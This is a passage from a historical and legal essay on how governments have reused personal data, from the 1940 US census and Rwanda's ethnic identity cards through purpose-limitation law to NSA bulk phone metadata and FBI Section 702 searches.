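The effect of the bureau's help is uncertain. Vincent Barabba, then the census director, wrote in a 1980 memo that the army's report had called the 1940 census the most important single source of information for the removals. But the bureau had also published less detailed county figures from the 1930 census. The army could probably have removed people without new tables, though more slowly and with more guesswork.

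### The Second War Powers Act

Capt also wanted the power to release individual records. Four days after Pearl Harbor he proposed an executive order to get around the law, without success. At a meeting in January 1942 he offered to give the defence authorities "further means of checking individuals" if they wanted the names of missing Japanese. The government's budget director refused to put the repeal into the administration's draft of the Second War Powers bill, so Capt arranged for the House Judiciary Committee to receive it as an amendment. Congress passed the bill with the amendment in late March.

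Section 1402 of the act allowed the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included the bureau, to give the department's records to any agency whose head requested them in writing for use in the conduct of the war. It covered records "now or hereafter" in the department's possession, including answers to the 1940 census. The power expired at the end of March 1947.

An executive order of May 1942 added weak oversight by requiring agencies to send the federal budget office a copy of any request for information "of a statistical character". The rule did not cover requests for names for police or surveillance purposes. These were the requests most likely to harm someone, and they were less likely than others to leave a record outside the departments involved.

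### The 1943 list

For decades the bureau maintained that it had named nobody. In 1988 it argued in print that the War Department could not have obtained names in 1942 because the law forbade bureau staff to reveal identifiable information, but Congress had lifted that ban in March of that year. Bovard (1989), in *How the Census Bureau Sent Japanese-Americans to Concentration Camps*, reports a spokesman's narrower argument that there had been no breach because the bureau gave out no names or exact addresses. The bureau may well have withheld these on the West Coast, but this was a poor defence of its conduct, since the army could carry out the removals with totals alone.

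In 2006 Hermann Habermann, a senior Census Bureau official, defended the bureau in the same debate. He reported in *Rejoinder* that a search of army and other records had found no evidence that the bureau illegally disclosed identities in 1942, and he invited his critics to produce some.

The following year, Anderson and Seltzer announced that they had found evidence of a different disclosure. The bureau's archived records contained no trace of it, but the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, whose office handled letters between departments, did. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that on 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau complied within seven days, and its memos bear the initials "JC".

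The Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* reports that 79 people were listed, while The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports 76. The youngest person listed was one year old at the time of the census, and one of the men worked for the Census Bureau.

In his letter, Morgenthau gave protecting the president as the reason for the request. His department included the Secret Service, which guarded Roosevelt. In March 1942, on a train to the Manzanar camp in California, Juichi Uyemoto had reportedly said that "we ought to have enough guts to kill Roosevelt". By the time of the request, 17 months later, he was in a mental hospital with schizophrenia. Even if he had been dangerous, that would hardly explain a list of every person of Japanese descent, including infants, on the other side of the country.

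The documents prove that the bureau gave the Secret Service names from the 1940 census. They do not show whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list, or that the bureau supplied names for the West Coast removals. The National Archives' *World War II Japanese American Incarceration* goes beyond this evidence when it describes the 1942 act as allowing the release of individual data that aided the removals.

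Seltzer told Scientific American that the quick reply pointed to a well-established path. That alone is weak evidence, because clerks could copy out fewer than 80 entries in a week even if nobody had asked before. The business records are stronger evidence. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine episodes in which the bureau released confidential business data under Section 1402, and found letters that listed 31 requests in 96 days of 1942. Most concerned war planning or procurement, though one was for shops' addresses so that the Treasury could send them posters for war bonds. Officials clearly had a routine for releasing data, but it is unknown how often they used it for data on people. The researchers also found five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none about Japanese Americans. According to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, the bureau gave the FBI information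 about other people in the census.

The absence of a West Coast list from the bureau's archive proves little, because the Washington list was missing from there too. Habermann's search of the army's files is stronger evidence that no West Coast list existed, and Anderson and Seltzer have themselves published evidence that the army did not use individual census records. Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, objects that they confuse a disorganised archive with a conspiracy. He is right that missing papers do not show intent, but they do make the bureau's old denials less reliable.

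### Whether a lawful disclosure can be a breach

Nobody in this debate argues that the 1943 disclosure was illegal. But the people on the list had answered in 1940 under a law that kept their forms from other agencies, and they could not take their answers back when Congress changed it. The government broke its promise to them. A defender could reply that citizens should know any statute can be repealed, but Taft's assurance that answering could harm nobody made no exception for war.

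The tables are harder to judge, because the bureau released many of them while the 1929 act was still fully in force. The act's ban on using information to a person's detriment seems to cover them, unless a total does not count as information about any person. Seltzer and Anderson report general agreement that the tables and Dedrick's help violated the spirit of the law, if not the letter. In *Discussion*, the statistician Stephen Fienberg accepts that the bureau broke no law in 1942 but finds its conduct unethical by today's standards.

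Kenneth Prewitt, census director in 2000, argues in *Statistics in the National Interest* that potential harm to a group is not a good test for withholding data. Almost any policy based on statistics benefits some groups at the expense of others, he says, so an agency that refused data on this ground would publish less and less. Anderson and Seltzer accept this for ordinary uses, such as dividing up public money, but argue that a table made to target a racial group is different because it turns a statistical system into a surveillance system. Their distinction is sound, though an agency may not know how a customer intends to use a table.

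Under Prewitt's own test, "mission harm", the bureau should avoid anything that makes people less willing to answer its questions. This gives a director a professional reason to refuse disclosures, as Austin did in 1939. Its weakness is that a secret disclosure does no such harm until somebody discovers it, which took almost 64 years for the Washington list.

### The apology and the Arab American tables

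Prewitt apologised for the bureau in March 2000, the day before Seltzer and Anderson presented their first paper on its wartime role. In a message to staff, he wrote that senior officials had actively cooperated with the internment. He admitted that the bureau had since obscured its role, and that some of its documents implied it had protected Japanese Americans' rights. He left open whether anyone had illegally released individual records, but said that even if no one had, this would not excuse the harm done with the tables.

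Prewitt later explained that he had apologized against the advice of senior staff, mainly to protect the 2000 census, which was under way during a public dispute over privacy. He hoped groups representing minorities would keep urging people to take part. After the discovery of the Washington list, he said he would have worded the apology differently.

He had also written that post-war safeguards ruled out a repeat. In 2004 the public learned that the bureau had made tables for the Department of Homeland Security showing where people of Arab ancestry lived, by postal code. Anderson and Seltzer date the release to 2003, and Scientific American to 2002. The department said it needed the figures to choose languages for airport signs, which Anderson and Seltzer dismiss as absurd. The case shows that the bureau would still compile figures on a vulnerable group for a security agency, but its effects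 are not comparable to those of 1942, because the data were already public and the actual use of the tables is unknown. Prewitt thought the bureau should have refused. Fienberg would have told the department where to find the public file and let it make its own table.

The bureau at first required senior staff to approve requests from law enforcement or intelligence agencies, or about sensitive groups. It soon dropped the rule. Habermann explains that the bureau had no authority to refuse data as sensitive and could not devise defensible criteria for refusing. Instead it began to publish who had ordered each special table and on what subject. This helps outsiders object, but it would have done little to protect Japanese Americans in 1942, because the bureau had openly published its first reports on them and few people with power objected.

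### Title 13 since 1954

Title 13 of the United States Code, the 1954 census statute, grew out of the 1929 act. The U.S. Census Bureau describes several challenges to the statute. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not protect a company's own copies of its census returns, in a case involving the St. Regis paper company. Congress then amended the law to cover such copies. Until 1976 the statute also let the bureau give individual data to state governors and courts. In 1982, after New York City had sought the bureau's address lists in a dispute over the 1980 count, the Supreme Court held that even those lists were confidential.

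In August 1980, four FBI agents came to a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize completed forms for an inquiry into faked answers and payroll fraud. An employee objected and alerted her superiors. Barabba, the census director, tracked down the head of the FBI at a restaurant, and they agreed that the Census Bureau would keep the forms. Staff locked them in a room with two locks. The FBI held one key and the Census Bureau held the other, and only census employees read the forms.

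The statute therefore held up in these disputes, though Congress had to fix it once. But none of them was much like 1942, when the White House, Congress and the bureau's director were all willing to open the records in wartime. Title 13 also does not stop the bureau from releasing totals about a group. The bureau now swaps some households' records between areas and adds small errors to its data, which makes it harder to identify a person from a table. The tables still show where a large community lives, which is one of their purposes.

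Leaving a question off the census is a more reliable protection. Officials planned to restore a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying it would help enforce voting rights. In response, History News Network recalled the wartime use of census data. The government dropped the question before the count.

The bureau's account of these challenges ends in 2002, so it cannot be used to judge whether confidentiality has held in 2025 and 2026, when federal agencies passed tax and benefit records to immigration enforcement. Title 13 protects census answers but does not cover the records that tax and benefit agencies collect. Congress could allow disclosure of census answers again, as it did in 1942 through one section of a long wartime bill.

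## Identity numbers, ethnic registers and the first purpose rules, 1945–1999

Officials in Rwanda began recording everyone as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa in the 1930s and wrote the label on identity cards. Leaders proposed removing it in 1956, 1958 and 1990, but it was still on the cards in April 1994, when Hutu extremists began to murder the country's Tutsi. Human Rights Watch (2014) estimates that the killers killed more than half a million people in three months, including about three quarters of the Tutsi population.

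### How the Belgian labels outlived Belgian rule

Before colonial rule in Rwanda, "Tutsi" and "Hutu" described status more than descent. According to Human Rights Watch's *History*, "Tutsi" seems at first to have meant someone rich in cattle, and "Hutu" a follower of someone more powerful. People could change category as their fortunes rose or fell. Belgium took over Rwanda from Germany after the First World War. Its administrators thought the Tutsi a superior race and decided that only Tutsi should hold office, so they had to determine who was Tutsi. They often couldn't tell from people's appearance, and tracing genealogies took too long, so they had every Rwandan declare a group. About 15% said Tutsi, 84% Hutu and 1% Twa, a small minority who had originally lived by hunting and gathering. Clerks recorded the answers in local government files and on cards that adults had to carry, and from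 then on they registered each child's group at birth.

Piton (2019), in *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?* ("Does paper ward off the threat?"), gives less weight to race as a motive. In the mid-1920s the colonial authorities wanted to track people for the courts and for taxes, and considered making them wear metal bracelets linked to a huge fingerprint register. They settled for identity booklets like those in the Belgian Congo, which listed the holder's group as one entry among many. On either account, the label's purpose was to help a colonial administration run the country.

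In the 1950s, with independence approaching, Belgium began to open public life to Hutu. After violence broke out in November 1959, it replaced about half of the Tutsi local authorities with Hutu. This required no new data, because officials could exclude Tutsi using the same label that had been used to reserve posts for them. The independent republic made the cards compulsory in 1964 and later used the label for quotas in schools and jobs, which KT Press, a Rwandan news site, puts at 90% for Hutu and 10% for Tutsi. The label also spread into other records. Birth registers had a column headed "family", where clerks entered the child's clan. In one register from the late 1970s, Piton found that someone had crossed out the heading and written "ethnicity" in pen.

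In June 1956 Rwanda's High Council asked the Belgians to remove the ethnic label from official documents. The senior Belgian official in Rwanda agreed, but his superiors did not act. The next year King Mutara Rudahigwa argued that the labels were based only on what people had declared, and suggested recording occupations instead. A group of Hutu intellectuals objected in their 1957 manifesto that removing the labels would hide discrimination and make it impossible to show with statistics. Some Belgian officials also wanted to keep the label for their surveys, and a second attempt to remove it in 1958 failed too.

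The manifesto's argument is serious, and minority groups elsewhere have made it too. But it is an argument for statistics, which don't require an ethnic label on every identity card. Seltzer and Anderson point out that a sample survey is of little help to anyone who wants a list of names.

In November 1990, a month after the mainly Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front attacked from Uganda, President Juvénal Habyarimana announced a new high-security identity card that would no longer state the holder's ethnicity. The government never made the change, which extremist newspapers campaigned against. One of them, *Kangura*, told its readers that 85% of Tutsi had already changed their ethnicity on paper.

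### Roadblocks and commune files

Dowden's *Death and Identity in Rwanda* describes two identity cards found at a roadblock in 1994. Each card showed its holder's name, place of residence, photograph and ethnic group, along with a number. One belonged to a 20-year-old Hutu and the other to a 39-year-old Tutsi man, whose photograph had blood across it.

*Digital identity architectures* lists minimal disclosure among the goals of an identity system, meaning that a check should reveal only the information it needs. Someone buying alcohol, for example, should be able to prove that they are over 18 without giving their name. The Rwandan card revealed the holder's ethnic group to anyone who could demand to see it, whatever the reason for the check. In 1994, people demanded the card at barriers that were often only a few hundred metres apart. Human Rights Watch's *The Organization* reports that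 officials needed educated people to read the documents at the barriers, and that many of these people tried to avoid the duty. KT Press quotes a survivor who chewed up her card at a roadblock so that the killers could not read it.

Perpetrators also used the cards in planned massacres. At Gikondo, a parish in Kigali, gendarmes with a list of names escorted Tutsi into the church. According to a United Nations officer whose testimony Piton quotes, the gendarmes took the adults' cards and compared them with the list. Militiamen then entered with machetes and clubs and killed for hours.

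Each commune, or local government area, kept files that supported the identity cards. The burgomaster, who ran the commune, made the final decision when someone's group was disputed. In Bwakira commune, a woman appealed for help because people were calling her children Tutsi and wanted to kill them. The burgomaster traced the family back to a file of April 1948, found that the great-grandfather was Hutu, and ruled that nobody must harm the children. The records could also put people in danger. Before the genocide, a friend in the commune office had given Jovithe Ryaka, a Tutsi, a card marked "Hutu". When Ryaka took it to be signed, the burgomaster fined the clerk 500 francs and issued a new card marked "Tutsi".

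The communes also sent monthly population reports, broken down by ethnicity, to the prefecture and the capital. Seltzer and Anderson write that organisers used this information to plan and carry out killings, but concede that nobody has yet described its role in detail. The best-documented episode is from Kibuye, where in early May 1994 the prefect, Clément Kayishema, reviewed the figures for the last quarter of 1993 and found that one commune had reported an increase of 52 Tutsi women instead of 53. His check shows that he cared about exact numbers during the killing, but not that he used them to direct an attack.

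The evidence is stronger for lists that officials made during the genocide itself. They registered displaced people in churches and other shelters, usually saying they needed the numbers to arrange food, and attackers often came soon afterwards. Officials also learned from the registration how many Tutsi were still alive and where. Some burgomasters then used household lists to record who had died and who had fled. A purpose rule does not protect against this kind of registration, because the officials could state a harmless purpose and pursue another.

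### What the neighbours already knew

Most Rwandans lived in the countryside, where killers seldom needed a card to recognise a Tutsi family. Local officials already kept watch for strangers, and the organisers mobilised hundreds of thousands of residents, many of them to search and spy. People could also disregard a card because of what others remembered about a family. Piton retells a case documented by the political scientist Timothy Longman, in which a young woman named Claudette had a Hutu card. When rumours spread in April 1994, people sent a delegation to her father's home region and learned that her grandfather had once been known as a Tutsi. Killers murdered her father and grandfather. Other killers judged by appearance. A witness told Human Rights Watch that men at a barrier had killed Hutu relatives of Kigali's prefect after mistaking them for Tutsi.

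The cards therefore mattered most for people far from home, just as records in the occupied Netherlands helped most where the searchers did not know the people they were looking for. Tens of thousands fled the capital, and nobody at a roadblock in another commune knew their families. Without the ethnic entry, the killers would have had to rely on looks, rumour or a message to someone's home village. Some Tutsi would have got through, and more Hutu would probably have died by mistake. Nobody knows how many victims died because of the ethnic entry on their card.

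This comparison may still understate the effect of registration, because what neighbours "knew" came partly from the state. Teachers made Tutsi pupils stand up separately in class, and every visit to the commune office confirmed a person's category. Ramapo College argues in an account of the cards that they made the genocide easier by identifying people and by teaching people to expect sharp divisions and react violently to ambiguity. The second effect is plausible but hard to measure, since Rwanda had no region without registration for comparison.

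### South Africa's register

Racial classification was the original purpose of South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950, not a later use. The act set up a register that assigned every resident to a racial group: white, coloured or "native", the act's word for black Africans. It defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, so an official could decide a case on hearsay about a person's friends. Boards heard disputes, and a ruling could put members of one family in different groups. Other laws then used the classification to determine where people could live, whom they could marry and whether they had to carry a pass.

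South Africa's Population Registration Act had announced beforehand that officials would compile the register from the 1951 census returns, so this was not a clear case of reuse. Seltzer and Anderson quote a description of the act as the "cornerstone" of apartheid, though they call for a full review of how data systems contributed to it. Parliament repealed the act in 1991.

For forty years the government used the register as its founders intended, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with the stated purpose would have found no violation.

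### The Social Security number

The Social Security number was created to track workers' wages, a purpose hardly anyone would object to. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, pensions depended on past wages, and many workers shared a name, so the government gave each worker an account number. The number acquired its later uses one at a time.

| Year | New use | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Recording workers' earnings | Treasury regulation under the Social Security Act |
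| 1943 | Any new federal system of permanent numbers for individuals | Executive Order 9397 |
| 1961 | Federal employees and taxpayers | Civil Service Commission decision; amendment to the tax code |
| 1967 | Members of the armed forces | Defense Department decision |
| 1970 | Customers of banks and brokers | Bank Secrecy Act |
| 1972 | Immigrants at entry; applicants for federally funded benefits | Social Security Amendments |
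| 1976 | State taxes, welfare, driver's licences and vehicle registration | Tax Reform Act of 1976 |
| 1986 | Children aged five and over whom taxpayers claim as dependents | Tax Reform Act of 1986 |
| 1996 | Marriage and professional licences, divorce decrees | Welfare reform act |

No statute declared the number a national identifier. President Roosevelt's 1943 order was meant to spare agencies the cost of separate numbering systems, but they made little use of the number until they bought computers in the 1960s. Each later expansion of its use had a sensible reason, such as catching tax evasion or tracing parents who owed child support. Some of the benefits were large. After the 1986 act, taxpayers claimed about seven million fewer dependents, many of whom had probably never existed or had appeared on two parents' returns.

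From 1946, the Social Security card bore the words "not for identification". The words made little difference because they did not forbid anyone, including private companies, to ask for the number. The Social Security Administration removed them in 1972. Many companies treated knowledge of the number as proof of identity, which made it valuable to thieves.

A shared identity number makes it easy to link records from different offices. Suppose a tax office and a welfare office each have forty clients called Mary Jones. Without a common number, clerks have to compare birth dates and old addresses, and they will make mistakes. If both offices use the same number for each person, a computer can pair all the records in a single run. The number reveals almost nothing about Mary Jones, but it removes a practical difficulty that had kept the files separate without any rule requiring it.

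### Fair information practices and "routine use"

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, appointed a committee to study computerised systems of personal records, chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware. Its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of fair information practice. Under the code, nobody should run a secret system of personal records, and people should be able to see their records, learn how organisations use them, and correct them. People should also be able to prevent information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, an early form of purpose limitation. Organisations should ensure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use and guard against misuse. The committee opposed turning the Social Security number into a universal identifier, and said people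 should be free to withhold it unless Congress had specifically required it.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, a few months after Watergate forced President Nixon to resign. The act bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without written consent, but it lists a dozen exceptions. The broadest is for a "routine use", which the act defines as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency creates a routine use by publishing a notice in the Federal Register and allowing thirty days for comments. It does not need approval from the person, Congress or a court. The committee would have left decisions about new uses to the person in the file, but Congress gave much of that power to the agency.

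The effect was visible by 1977, when Richardson's old department compared the federal payroll with state welfare rolls to find employees who were drawing benefits improperly. Lawyers at the Civil Service Commission objected that the government had not collected personnel records to detect welfare fraud. The agencies declared the disclosure a routine use and went ahead. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that allowed such matching programmes but required written agreements for them, and independent checks before an agency cut anyone's benefits.

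Courts have sometimes read the exception more strictly. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), naval investigators had passed a file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. A federal appeals court ruled that compatibility requires "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reason for collecting a record and the reason for disclosing it. It found too little convergence between a criminal investigation and a personnel decision. The ruling limited which disclosures count as "compatible", but a court can enforce that limit only if someone finds out about the disclosure and sues.

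Another exception in the Privacy Act lets an agency hand over records for law enforcement when the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies the records and the activity they are needed for. The wartime act of 1942 had also relied on a written request from an agency head. The Privacy Act lets the CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies exempt their systems from many of its rules, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents.

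The act made it unlawful for government agencies to deny people a benefit for refusing to give their Social Security number, unless a federal statute required it. It exempted systems that already required the number under earlier rules. Two years later Congress let the states require it for taxes, welfare and driving licences, which cover most of an adult's dealings with a state government. Use of the number continued to spread because Congress kept adding exceptions to its own rule.

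### From the OECD to the German census judgment

By the late 1970s several European countries had data protection laws, and governments worried that differing rules would obstruct trade. In September 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted privacy guidelines. Under the guidelines, an organisation should state its purposes no later than when it collects the data. It should use the data only for those purposes or for others that are "not incompatible" with them, and state any new purpose when it makes the change. Other uses need the person's consent or the authority of law. The guidelines allow exceptions for national security, but these should be as few as possible and made known to the public. The guidelines are not binding, but the Council of Europe put a similar rule into a binding treaty the following year.

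West Germany planned a census for April 1983 under an act that also let municipalities use the answers to correct their population registers. Answers given for statistics could therefore change a person's official record. Many people threatened a boycott, and the Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due.

On 15 December 1983, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop exercising their rights, for example by staying away from a political meeting. It also held that computers meant no personal data could be considered trivial any longer, because a harmless fact can become revealing when linked to others. The state may therefore compel people to give personal data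 only under a clear law, in an overriding public interest, and for a purpose the legislature has defined precisely. It may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes it has yet to decide.

The court accepted that statistics are different, since nobody can list in advance every question a census will help to answer. In return, the statistical office must keep its data separate from the rest of government and remove identifying details as early as possible. The comparison with the registers broke that separation, so the court struck it down, along with other transfers to public authorities. It upheld most of the census, which went ahead in 1987 under a new act.

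The American statute binds agencies, and Congress can amend it by an ordinary vote. The German right also binds the legislature, so it offers some protection when lawmakers widen the purposes for which data may be used. But lawmakers can still authorise surveillance if they do so precisely. This requirement may partly explain why the Max Planck Institute could count thousands of separate surveillance provisions in German law.

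### The compatibility test in the GDPR

The European Union adopted purpose limitation in a 1995 directive and carried it into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under Article 5, an organisation's purposes for collecting personal data must be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. For other new uses that rest on neither consent nor a specific law, Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider when judging compatibility.

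Suppose a city's schools ask parents about their children's diets so the kitchens can prepare lunch. The city's integration office then asks for the names and addresses of families who chose halal meals so it can invite them to language classes.

- **Link between the purposes:** There is hardly any. Feeding a child has nothing to do with teaching the parents a language.
- **Context of collection:** Parents told the school because their child had to eat there. They would not expect another office to receive the answer.
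- **Nature of the data:** A halal meal suggests a family's religion, which the GDPR treats as specially protected.
- **Possible consequences:** An invitation is harmless, but the city would now have a list of probable Muslim households with their addresses.
- **Safeguards:** Encryption would protect the list from thieves. It would not protect the families from the office that holds the key.

The new use fails because the school could reach the same parents without creating a list, by sending every family a leaflet about the classes. If kitchen staff only wanted to count last year's halal meals to order the right amount of food, that use would pass easily.

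Now suppose that parliament passes a law ordering schools to send the list to the police for public security. The school no longer has to apply the five factors, because Article 6(4) exempts uses based on a law that is necessary and proportionate for certain public aims, including national security, defence, crime prevention and taxation. The legislature now decides whether the list can be shared, though a court can still strike down the law as disproportionate. A separate directive governs what the police do with the list. It lets them reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate.

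The GDPR does not apply when an intelligence service uses the list for national security, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. How well people are protected then depends on each country's laws and on courts that may never learn of the case.

### What the rules assume about a government

Purpose limitation depends on data holders stating the real purpose and on someone independent being able to check it. It also depends on the legislature not simply authorising whatever the government wants, and on officials obeying a court that rules against them. Where these conditions hold, the rule can restrict how data is used. It gave the reservist in *Britt* a case against the navy, and it stopped German town halls from correcting their registers with census answers.

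In Rwanda in 1994 these conditions did not hold. The burgomaster who ruled on a family's ethnicity might also be organising the patrols that hunted Tutsi, and a complaint about misuse of the commune's files would have gone to him. South Africa's courts could enforce the register's purpose, but that purpose was itself unjust. The American wartime case lies in between, since the courts were working and Congress changed the law through ordinary legislation.

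Some safeguards depend less on a future government's restraint. France passed a law in 1978 that restricted the computer storage of data on people's racial origins, politics and religion. A later government could repeal it, but would then have to collect the missing data, as the authorities in occupied France did. Seltzer and Anderson also describe a survey whose designers kept answers and identities in separate files. They stored the only file that could link the two in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order its release.

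## Telephone and internet metadata, 2001–2026

Storing names separately protects people much less in telephone records, or metadata, than in surveys, because a pattern of calls and movements can identify someone without a name. Since 2001, governments in the United States, Europe, Australia and Israel have collected metadata in bulk, or ordered companies to keep it, so that police and intelligence agencies can search it.

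### What metadata reveals

*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, measured how few location records single out one person. The researchers used 15 months of records on 1.5 million phone customers in a European country. Each record gave the hour of a call and the antenna that handled it. They picked a few of one customer's records at random and checked whether any other customer had records with the same hours and antennas. Four records singled out 95% of customers, and two were enough for more than half. Someone who knows where a coworker was on four occasions could therefore probably find all of that coworker's records in a file without names.

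Blurring the data helps little. The share of unique traces falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the areas or time slots ten times coarser multiplies that share by about 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. Linking a unique trace to a name requires some outside knowledge about the person, but an agency that can order the phone company to name the subscriber can readily make that link.

The numbers a person calls can be as revealing as their location. For *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer and two Stanford colleagues collected phone records from more than 800 volunteers. One volunteer had spoken to a cardiology practice, a laboratory and a pharmacy, and called the hotline for a heart monitor. Without access to the content of the calls, the researchers inferred that the volunteer had an irregular heartbeat and confirmed it from public sources.

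### The bulk telephone programme

After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk without a court order. In 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order a business to hand over records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the phone companies' records were relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them and nobody could find those calls without searching everything. It also relied on a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company.

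The court accepted this and renewed its order about every ninety days, according to an official summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). The companies sent new records daily and the NSA kept them for five years. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders.

The main safeguard restricted searches. An analyst could start only from a number that one of 22 NSA officials had approved, on a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to a listed terrorist group. The analyst could then follow that number's contacts for three steps, a method known as contact chaining. If each number had 75 contacts who had not yet appeared in the chain, the third step alone would add 421,875 numbers.

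| Step | Calculation | Numbers reached at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts of the first number | 75 | 75 |
| Their contacts | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| Their contacts in turn | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

In 2012 the NSA started searches from about 300 phone numbers. On the same assumption, the results would cover up to 127 million numbers. The agency put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store", which analysts could search without a new finding of suspicion. The suspicion requirement therefore restricted the starting numbers much more than it restricted whose records were collected in the results.

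The true reach was probably smaller, because friends have friends in common. If each number led to 40 new ones at each step, the third step would reach 64,000 numbers. A shared number, such as a bank's helpline, increases the reach because it connects thousands of strangers.

### The alert list and the oversight board

The NSA broke the search rule almost from the start. Beginning in 2006, it compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers. In January 2009 the government told the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or 11%, had met the standard of suspicion. The agency explained that some staff had thought the rule covered only archived records, and that nobody there had fully understood how the system worked. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had "so frequently and systemically violated" the rules that they had never functioned effectively.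 For about six months the agency needed the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that weighs counter-terrorism measures against privacy, reviewed the programme after Snowden's leak. Its chairman, David Medine, presented the findings to Congress in February 2014 (Medine, 2014). The board concluded that the programme went beyond what Section 215 allowed (as summarised by the law firm Hunton), because records of everyone's calls could not all be relevant to an investigation and because the statute let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. Two of the five members disagreed with this legal conclusion.

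The board found repeated compliance violations but no sign of deliberate abuse. It could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The closest was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack.

The agencies' best argument was that the programme worked quickly and covered gaps between services. Before the 2001 attacks, the NSA intercepted calls to a safe house in Yemen without realising that one caller, the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar, was in San Diego. Officials said the programme would have revealed his location. The board replied that the agencies had failed mainly because they did not share what they already knew. That is persuasive about this case, but a record of a few successes would not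 settle how useful the programme might have been in an emergency.

A federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015. The next month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and limited chains to two steps. In the example above, the last step then reaches 5,625 numbers instead of 421,875. The NSA still received 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the new law, because companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system by early 2019, and the legal power lapsed in March 2020. The board found that the replacement programme had cost about $100 million and twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

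### How the FBI searched foreign intelligence for Americans

A larger programme continues under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order (Goitein, 2026, *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*). The agencies obtain both metadata and content, including messages between the foreign targets and Americans. Agents can search this collection for a particular American without a warrant.

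The collection's mandate is foreign intelligence, but for years the FBI could also search it for evidence of ordinary crimes. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that from about 2016, Justice Department reviewers found more and more improper searches, many by staff who had fundamentally misunderstood the rules. Agents often used "batch jobs", which run many search terms at once, so one mistake could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Constitution.

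*FBI Section 702 query violations* describes more than 20,000 searches on people linked to groups suspected of involvement in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Justice Department judged these searches unlikely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion released in 2023 described a batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify the search. Agents also searched for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

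The FBI now publishes yearly counts of searches that use an American's name, phone number or other identifier. The counts below come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) by ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies; the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*; and *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

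| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans | Repeated terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million | included |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | included |
| 2022 | 119,383 | removed |
| 2023 | 57,094 | removed |
| 2024 | 5,518 | removed |
| 2025 | 7,413 | removed |

The 2021 figure includes about 1.9 million search terms for possible victims of foreign hackers. Without them, the count still fell about 86% from 2021 to 2022. The count rose 34% in 2025, an increase ODNI calls slight. The counts also overstate some searches, because if one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI's systems count all 50.

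### New rules and uncounted searches

In 2019 the FBI made staff write down a reason for searching Section 702 data for an American, but widespread violations continued. In 2021 and 2022 it required advance approval for sensitive searches and changed its software so that staff no longer searched the data by accident. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. The renewal required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned most searches made solely for evidence of a crime, one way the collection had drifted into ordinary policing.

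The same law widened the mandate elsewhere by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025, the surveillance court rejected the government's first application to collect on that subject because the rules protecting Americans were not explicit enough. It approved a corrected version in April. Congress debated the extension and the court forced a change before collection began, so this expansion was decided more openly than the FBI's criminal searches.

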